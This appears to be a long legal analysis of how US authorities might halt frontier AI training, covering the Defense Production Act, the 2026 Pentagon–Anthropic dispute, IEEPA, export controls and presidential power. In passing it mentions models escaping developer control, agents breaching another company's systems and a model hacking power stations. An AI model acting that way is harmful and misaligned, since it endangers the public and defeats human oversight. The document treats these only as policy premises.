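In 1952, Congress allowed the mine owners to seek compensation after the normal time limit had passed. The owners argued that the closure had taken their property, which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for. The Court of Claims agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). It reasoned that the government had never occupied the mines, had no use for the gold, and had temporarily restricted how the owners used workers and equipment during a war that demanded far greater sacrifices from others. Justice Harlan dissented, objecting that compensation should not depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the premises.

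If judges followed *Central Eureka*, an AI company would probably receive nothing for a 90-day halt. It would bear losses of about $540 million if 100,000 chips sat idle, or several billion dollars if a broader order stopped all its research. The company would reply that, unlike in *Central Eureka*, the country was not at war. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a peacetime case, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking and that judges should consider a ban's length along with the other circumstances. The Court also suggested that bans lasting more than a year deserve special scepticism, so repeated extensions of an AI halt would strengthen the companies' claims.

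The government would be more likely to owe compensation if it took over the chips. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for operating losses at a coal mine during the period it had seized the mine to prevent a strike. An order that handed a company's data centre to government researchers would be much closer to that seizure than to the closure of the gold mines. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953.

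### The argument for a halt under the Act

To defend a halt under section 101, government lawyers would need a court to accept three premises:

- computing power is something the president can allocate;
- allocation can mean stopping an activity as well as redirecting supplies;
- stopping large training runs would promote the national defence.

The premise about computing power is the easiest to defend. The Act's definition of materials includes products and components, which would cover chips, and its definition of facilities includes buildings and services connected with their use, which would cover data centres. Services include work needed to develop or use a critical technology. Mehra's complaint that Biden's order was not about tangible goods is weak here, because data centres and chips are tangible. Presidents have also interpreted the Act broadly. Roll Call reports that recent determinations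 under a different part of the Act described transformers and transmission lines as essential to the national defence.

Whether the allocation power can be used to reduce production is much less certain. The Korean War controls reduced the output of some civilian goods, such as copper pipes and aluminium pans, because manufacturers had less metal to make them. Current Commerce Department regulations support the government more strongly, since their examples of allocation orders include telling a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibiting the use of particular facilities. The Act therefore allows officials to restrict production in at least some circumstances.

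The objection that the Act exists to increase output is still strong in a narrower form. Officials cut civilian production in the Korean War to supply something else, and the order against the gold mines had the same purpose. A halt on AI training would instead stop production because the product itself might be dangerous, and no president is known to have used the Act that way. Congress usually deals with dangerous products, such as untested drugs, through statutes that define the danger and explain how a company can get permission to proceed, but Section 101 does neither.

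The Institute for Law & AI's analysis offers the government limited support on this point. Bullock and colleagues thought it "reasonably likely" that officials would use the Act's priority and allocation powers for some kind of AI oversight, but that prediction does not address whether courts would uphold such use. Their criticism of the "production… not restriction" argument concerned Biden's reporting rules, which did not restrict training. Rozenshtein points out that the Act clearly authorises some economic compulsion, but thinks the government's case weakens as its demands move beyond priority access to existing products. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic significance.

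The government's best argument on national defence is about cyberattacks. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security, preparation for accidental and human-caused emergencies, and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". Even Mehra, who wants a narrow definition, accepts that people now understand national security to include protecting power grids and communication networks from cyberattack. The threat from a model that could break into hospitals or power stations would fall within the Act's definition much more clearly than the job losses and discrimination that Mehra criticised Biden for including.

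Mehra's objection to speculative threats is also weaker than it was in January 2025. OpenAI's agents have since breached another company's systems, and the government has restricted models because of their ability to attack software. But a halt is meant to prevent harm from models that do not exist yet, so officials would need evidence that the next training runs were likely to produce something worse. An argument based only on a general fear of superintelligent AI would have a much weaker connection to the Act's definition.

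The companies would also quote the president. Trump's administration has argued that rapid AI progress protects the country from China, so a judge would expect the Commerce Department to explain why slowing it would now do the same. An agency may lawfully change its position if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. The Act leaves much to the president's judgement, so courts would be reluctant to dispute classified evidence about the danger, though they would be more willing to decide for themselves what "allocate" means.

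Officials could make the order more like the closure of the gold mines by moving chips to defence work instead of leaving them idle. If federal agencies, hospitals and power companies urgently needed computing power to find and repair software flaws using existing AI models, an order could reserve capacity at the largest developers for this work and prohibit frontier training while the shortage lasted. This would redistribute a scarce resource, which is what allocation normally means.

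This version would also be easier to reconcile with the Commerce Department's regulations, which allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption of civilian supply. The department could try to remove that condition with a temporary regulation under section 709, but a judge would notice if it did so on the day it halted an industry. The shortage would also have to be real. If the agencies and hospitals could use only a tenth of the chips, the companies would ask why they could not train models on the rest.

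## The Pentagon's 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, including two that the company had ruled out. Anthropic refused, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

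### The disputed terms

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a looser usage policy than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

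In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered that all its AI contracts include similar wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language over the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

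### The deadline and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. He also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

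On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demands. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He is not known to have taken any formal step under the Defense Production Act.

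The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It rested on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that no American company had received the designation before.

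In a four-page memorandum giving the reasons for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two lawsuits

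Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it filed separate challenges because the statutes grant separate powers. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
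| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the Pentagon |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Government's appeal of the March ruling still open in October | Request for a rehearing pending in late November |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the law used to block the first drilling moratorium in 2010. Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk,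 and the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

By August, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model of its kind, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company. Lin found the distrust hard to believe, because Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and agencies were already working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. But she rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

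The judges in Washington were much more deferential. In April, they refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covered, according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no violation of the First Amendment or of due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

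The different statutes explain only part of this split, since the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described the threats it meant. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, and full appeals courts seldom rehear cases.

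The two sides are not known to have settled. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Lin has set aside the wider boycott and the other agencies' bans.

### What the refusal cost

Federal customers left within days. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for agencies, suspended Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts. Anthropic presented evidence in court that cancellations could reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's actual losses are not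 public.

The direct loss was small relative to Anthropic's size. The whole $200 million agreement would have covered about two days of the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That spending was still growing fast, so the designation did not stop the company from expanding.

Uncertainty among private customers was potentially much more expensive. A contractor that used Claude for both military and civilian work had to decide whether separating the two was worth the effort. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, which went further than the ruling required. Some consumers did the opposite and downloaded Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of Anthropic's refusal.

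The government was soon dealing with Anthropic again. In April, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. An agency's threats against a developer are weaker when it needs the developer's model and cannot easily buy a substitute.

### How rivals and their staff behaved

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Altman said OpenAI opposed the designation and shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. He soon admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

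Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before the deadline. Rozenshtein wrote that other leading developers had accepted them for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Google competed with Anthropic for government business but also owned part of the company and rented it chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon did not join Hegseth's boycott. In March they told their cloud customers that Claude would remain available for work unrelated to defence, though none of them gave up Pentagon business for Anthropic's sake.

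On the day Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google asked to file a supporting brief in their personal capacities. In the Washington case, Anthropic also had the support of retired military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Rozenshtein. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears on that docket in its own name. Technology trade associations did file a brief, which lets companies object to a dangerous precedent without individually antagonizing an important customer.

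### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon argued that voters choose the government, the government answers for how it fights, and a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. It also objected that commanders could not plan around having to call a software company. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

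Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. The company presented the two limits as a judgement about what its product could safely do. In May, its lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

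The Pentagon had a good reason to change suppliers, and even Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier. But that reason does not justify treating a company as a potential saboteur for refusing a contract term. The democratic argument is stronger in the case of a pause. Anthropic refused to sell its technology for two purposes, whereas a developer that ignored a pause would be claiming the right to continue an activity that elected officials thought might endanger everyone. The developer could fairly reply that Congress should make that decision, rather than a cabinet secretary setting a deadline.

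### Procurement as leverage for a pause

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms by leaving its contract unchanged. Rivals that accepted the terms won business, and Anthropic was worse off for refusing. A pause would reverse these incentives, because a company that kept training could take customers from those that stopped. Officials would therefore need a larger threat than the one that failed in February.

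The threat of losing a contract would probably not be enough to make a developer pause training. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 90 days would cost more than twice the value of Anthropic's entire Pentagon agreement, and a halt that idled all of the company's research computing would cost more than 30 times that value. A developer that opposed the pause for commercial reasons would be better off giving up the contract, unless it expected the blacklisting to spread to other customers or last for years.

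Hegseth's boycott was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and also rent computing power to Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced them to cut off the chips Anthropic uses to train models and serve customers. An administration could use the same kind of boycott against a developer that refused to pause, and it would work much faster than a fine. However, Lin held that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the boycott, and the Washington ruling concerned the other designation. Officials may be able to control what contractors put into military systems, but that does not let them choose the contractors' other customers.

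### Whether Anthropic would resist a halt

Anthropic's refusal in February is weak evidence that it would refuse a pause. It had said for months that two uses of its model were unsafe, and complying would have meant abandoning that position. A pause would require more caution from a company that has already called for slower development and delayed its own pretraining, though Amodei opposes a full halt. The June directive on Fable 5 is a better comparison. Anthropic disputed that order too, but shut down two models the same day because officials had invoked a legal power instead of offering a contract.

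Anthropic would still have reason to be suspicious, because the administration has called it a radical-left threat to national security. Its lawyers would look closely at any request that applied to Anthropic alone, and would probably want a written legal basis and proof that officials had asked OpenAI and Google for the same thing. A halt that applied only to Anthropic could easily put the two sides back in court.

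### The defences available to an opponent

A developer that opposed a halt, as Meta might, could not simply copy Anthropic's case. Lin's First Amendment ruling depended on unusually direct evidence of retaliation, including public posts by the president and Hegseth attacking Anthropic's views. If officials imposed the same halt on every large developer and cited the danger of the next models, a judge would have little reason to infer retaliation. A judge would have more reason if officials punished Meta more harshly than other companies that had refused, especially after Mark Zuckerberg had criticised the policy.

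The due process argument would also be weaker. Lin thought the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic before acting because the Pentagon had shown no urgency. In an emergency, officials could justify acting before a hearing. The Constitution also does not normally require individual hearings for a rule that covers a whole industry, though it is less clear whether that would apply to an order naming five companies. Meta's best arguments would probably be that no statute authorised the halt and that officials had not explained it properly.

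The September ruling, if it survives, would give the Pentagon more room to punish a company that refused. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association, warns that the decision broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. Officials could argue that a model trained in defiance of safety warnings was too risky for military systems, a more technical reason than their distrust of Anthropic. But the developer could continue training the model even if the Pentagon couldn't use it.

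The timetable would matter as much as the legal theory. Anthropic waited 171 days for its main ruling in California and 200 days in Washington, so a 90-day halt would have ended long before either. The emergency rulings came after 17 and 30 days and reached opposite results. A developer challenging a short halt would effectively win or lose at the emergency stage, when a judge has seen little evidence and must weigh the company's losses against a danger that officials may describe only in secret.

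## Emergency and export powers after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, or a judge read it narrowly, the president's lawyers would probably turn to the laws on economic emergencies and exports. Officials can use both within hours, and a wilful violation of either can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But Congress wrote these laws to control dealings with foreigners, and a training run in Texas may have very little foreign involvement.

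### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis for most US sanctions, lets the president restrict certain transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA did not authorise these tariffs.

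The government relied on a power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating does not include taxing, and that a tariff is a tax. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. When Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and imposed strict limits. The majority chose not to decide what else the power over imports allows.

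The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it, as the Court had when it struck down President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the key provision and found that, apart from the one in dispute, none involved raising money. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

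Only three justices joined the part of the Supreme Court's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine to the president and refused to exempt foreign affairs from it, and Kavanaugh doubted that this part would bind courts in later cases. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's proposals overstated the ruling by attributing both positions to the Court. The reader was right, however, that all six justices in the majority treated the fact that no earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA as strong evidence against one. No president appears to have used IEEPA to stop an American company's research at home, either.

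A halt to training would avoid the main legal problem with the tariffs, which the government had to defend as a kind of regulation. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The government would still have to show that a training run is the kind of transaction IEEPA covers.

### A training run under IEEPA

Declaring a national emergency would be the easy part of using emergency powers to stop an American developer from beginning a 10^26 FLOP training run in Texas, on its own chips and with American engineers. The president can renew an emergency every year, and the one President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis is still in force. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review the declaration at all.

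The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. If officials feared that the new model would escape its developer's control, the threat would come from inside the country, in Texas. Citing the risk that foreign spies might steal the model or foreign hackers might misuse it would probably satisfy the requirement, but that risk is a better reason to order tighter security or cut off foreign users than to stop the training. The president may also use IEEPA only to "deal with" the declared threat. In May 2025 the US trade court held that the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking failed this test, because they put pressure on foreign governments without dealing with the drugs themselves. The Supreme Court did not decide that question.

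IEEPA also covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and this requirement would be the hardest for the government to meet. The chips in Texas may have come from Taiwan, but their manufacturer no longer owns them, and any foreign shareholders in the developer would not normally own its equipment. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, the president's emergency powers would extend to nearly every listed American company, and judges tend to require clear wording from Congress before accepting such a broad reading.

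Whether IEEPA applies could depend on the developer's financing. The law lets the president prohibit the "use" of property in which a foreigner has an "interest", which the Treasury has long defined to include indirect interests. If a Japanese investor owned part of the data centre, or a foreign bank held the chips as collateral for a loan, the government could make a serious argument for forbidding the developer to use them. But a halt on this basis would bind companies according to who financed them, so a developer that paid for its own chips, as Google largely can, might escape it.

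IEEPA's exception for "informational materials" keeps the president from restricting trade in things like books, films and news. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to ban new downloads of the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the ban partly because of this exception. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its outputs may also qualify. The exception would be less useful to a developer fighting a halt, because it protects the exchange of information across borders, while a halt stops computers from doing calculations. The Treasury has also applied the exception only to works that already exist. A foreign company that sold training data would have a better claim to it.

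IEEPA is therefore a poor basis for stopping the training run, but the president could use it to restrict many of the developer's foreign dealings. He could block foreign investment in the developer, bar it from renting computers abroad, or prohibit it from serving customers in particular countries. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Biden's 2023 AI order also used IEEPA to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

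The president could ban imports of new AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The tariff ruling does not remove this power, since Roberts gave blocking imports as an example of what IEEPA allows. An import ban would limit future training runs, but a developer with 100,000 chips already installed could finish its current run.

Another emergency law applies more directly to domestic equipment. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president shut down or take over certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and Bullock and colleagues note that these might include computers and servers. They think officials are unlikely to use it. The section mostly concerns radio stations and devices that an enemy could use for navigation, so a judge would probably doubt that it gives the president power over AI training.

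### What export controls can stop

Export controls do not require a declared emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad, and can block the export by refusing the licence. This power generally applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person.

Export powers are easiest to apply to chips. In November 2026 the department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The bureau wants to hinder those companies from training advanced models, so the government already uses export law to limit training abroad. The rule also requires licences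 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for American companies whose suppliers report the shipments. Officials could try to withdraw that exclusion from a developer that refused to pause. The developer would then struggle to expand in those countries, but it could keep using its chips in Texas.

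Model weights fit export law well when a company sends them abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their models on American servers, so foreign customers can use a model whose weights never leave the country (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Commerce Department never enforced it and formally rescinded it as part of the November chip rule.

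Export controls affect a training run most directly when they restrict foreign staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent US resident. A licence requirement for a run's weights and source code could therefore immediately bar many of its engineers from working on it. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 this way for two weeks in June 2026, until Lutnick exempted them in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model. A company could still continue a run with its remaining staff.

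It is much less clear that a customer abroad who types a question into Claude receives an export. Harvard Law Review points out that the customer never sees the model's weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In 2016 the department also said that merely potential access to technology was not a "release" of it. The department's best reply now would be that a foreign rival could use the answers for distillation. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that an answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone develop a cyberweapon. But in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

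The June letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Bloomberg published it four days after Anthropic received it, which settled the question of its legal basis. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted foreign nationals everywhere and did not say which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. It also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology, which fits the case better.

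Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress that officials had evaluated the risks of "the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. Export law is suited to controlling dissemination. A letter about an unfinished model could restrict who saw it, but the company could continue training.

One part of the 2018 act does let the government control what US persons do inside the country. It covers their activities, "wherever located", that relate to specific nuclear devices, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Officials might use it against a developer training a model to design a particular pathogen, but it is a weak basis for stopping a general-purpose model that might help a terrorist.

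The table shows what each law could probably stop, assuming that any use of IEEPA dealt with a genuine foreign threat.

| Part of the company's work | IEEPA | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training on US chips the company owns | Probably not | No |
| Foreign engineers' work on that training | Uncertain | Yes, if they need controlled code or weights |
| New chips for US data centres | Yes, by blocking imports | No |
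| New chips for data centres abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign investment in the company | Yes | No |
| Sending weights abroad | Uncertain, because of the information exception | Yes |
| Serving foreign customers | Uncertain, because of the information exception | Disputed |

Officials could badly damage a developer's business by using several of these measures together, and the threat alone might persuade the developer to pause. But they would be using powers over foreign trade to stop domestic research, and a judge who recognized this might rule against them.

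### Truman's steel mills and Jackson's three categories

Without a suitable statute, a president could claim that the Constitution lets him stop the training. Truman made a similar claim in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, citing his authority as president and commander-in-chief. The day after he seized the mills, he told Congress that it could overrule him, and Congress took no action. Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected Truman's claim because the seizure was an attempt to make law, which is Congress's job. The companies got their mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

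Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has Congress's powers as well as his own.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
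- If the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone.

Jackson placed Truman's steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". Congress had passed laws on seizing property, with conditions that Truman had not met, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes.

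If Congress has said nothing about halting AI training, a halt would fall in the zone of twilight, and the government would argue that a president must be able to respond to sudden danger. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated Congress's silence as consent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages, although no statute specifically authorised this. But presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments since 1799, and they have no similar history of halting private research. The companies would also deny that Congress had been silent. They would cite the Defense Production Act, IEEPA and the export laws, and argue that the president was evading the limits in all of them.

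The government would have its best argument during an actual attack. If a model were already hacking into power stations, the president's duty to defend the country might justify shutting down the computers it was running on for a few days. The same duty would not justify a 90-day halt for companies whose models had not attacked anything.

If Congress voted down a president's request for the power to halt training, the same order would be at the lowest ebb of presidential power. It would almost certainly fail in court, because the Constitution does not give the president sole power over domestic industry. The vote would matter to judges, who rarely infer much from the many bills that die for lack of time. A president who asked Congress and lost would therefore be in a worse legal position than one who had never asked, which could discourage an administration from seeking the law it needs.

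### The first weeks after an order

If the Commerce Secretary ordered every large developer to stop training, citing IEEPA and the president's constitutional powers, most would probably stop that day, save their partly trained models and use their chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter but obeyed it within hours, and the risk of prison would deter engineers from continuing.

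Lawsuits would follow within days. Meta is the most likely large developer to sue, but a much smaller company could sue instead. Two toy companies, five other small businesses and 12 states brought the tariff cases. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the June letter 11 days after Anthropic received it, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

The challengers would probably sue in federal district court in Washington or northern California. The choice of court matters because the Supreme Court ruled that the toy companies, which had won in the Washington district court, should have sued in the trade court. The justices struck down the tariffs in the other businesses' case. A challenge to an order to stop training would not normally belong in the trade court, but a challenge to a ban on importing chips might.

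The companies would mainly argue that IEEPA does not cover domestic training and that the Constitution gives the president no separate power to stop it. They would add that officials had explained the order badly, the argument that defeated the first drilling moratorium in 2010. They would not have that second argument against export controls, because Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company challenging an "is informed" letter would have to show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Officials might therefore prefer a letter that stopped less of the company's work but was easier to defend.

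A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. The order usually lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get but can last until the case ends. In four earlier cases, challengers got a preliminary injunction between nine days and just over five weeks after suing.

| Government action | Time from lawsuit to injunction | During the appeal |
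|---|---|---|
| TikTok download ban, 2020 | 9 days | Blocked |
| First drilling moratorium, 2010 | 15 days | Blocked, then replaced |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | About 3 weeks | Stayed in force |
| Tariffs, 2025 | 37 days | Stayed in force |

An injunction might not let anyone resume training, because the government would immediately ask for a stay, which suspends the injunction during an appeal. The toy companies sued on 22 April 2025 and won their injunction on 29 May (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*). By 2 June, the government's request for an emergency stay was before an appeals court (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Donald Trump*, 2025). Lower courts suspended both rulings against the tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the government could keep collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court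 ruled, 304 days after the toy companies had sued.

The Court can move much faster than it did in the tariff case. It decided the steel case within eight weeks of the seizure. At that speed, it would rule on a 90-day AI halt about five weeks before the halt ended. At the speed of the tariff case, it would rule about seven months after the halt had ended.

Judges deciding whether to suspend an injunction would compare what each side stood to lose. The government can refund tariffs, of which it had collected more than $130 billion, but it cannot give a developer back three months of progress, which favours the companies. However, if the government is right about the danger, a later ruling in its favour cannot undo the harm from a model that a company trained in the meantime.

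An injunction might also cover only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally may not use injunctions to protect people outside the case. If Meta won, it might resume training while OpenAI and Google still had to wait. Those two companies would then have good reason to sue, even if they had been willing to pause provided everyone else paused too.

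Losing in court would not necessarily end the government's effort either. Within hours of the tariff ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another statute, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. If it lost an AI case under IEEPA, it could order a new halt under the Defense Production Act, if that act was still in force, and the companies would have to bring a new challenge.

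### Whether courts would defer in a real emergency

In his dissent in the tariff case, Kavanaugh argues in detail for deference. He thinks Congress deliberately gives presidents broad powers over foreign affairs and national security because it cannot predict every danger, and that courts should not demand extra clarity from Congress before letting presidents use them. He cites *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court found that a general authorisation to use military force let the government detain an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban.

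Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals argues that presidents can do "quite a lot by edict", and that officials who believed a company was building an uncontrollable weapon of mass destruction would send the FBI to stop it, whatever the law said. This prediction is plausible for the first few days. Judges who had seen alarming classified evidence might also hesitate to let a training run continue.

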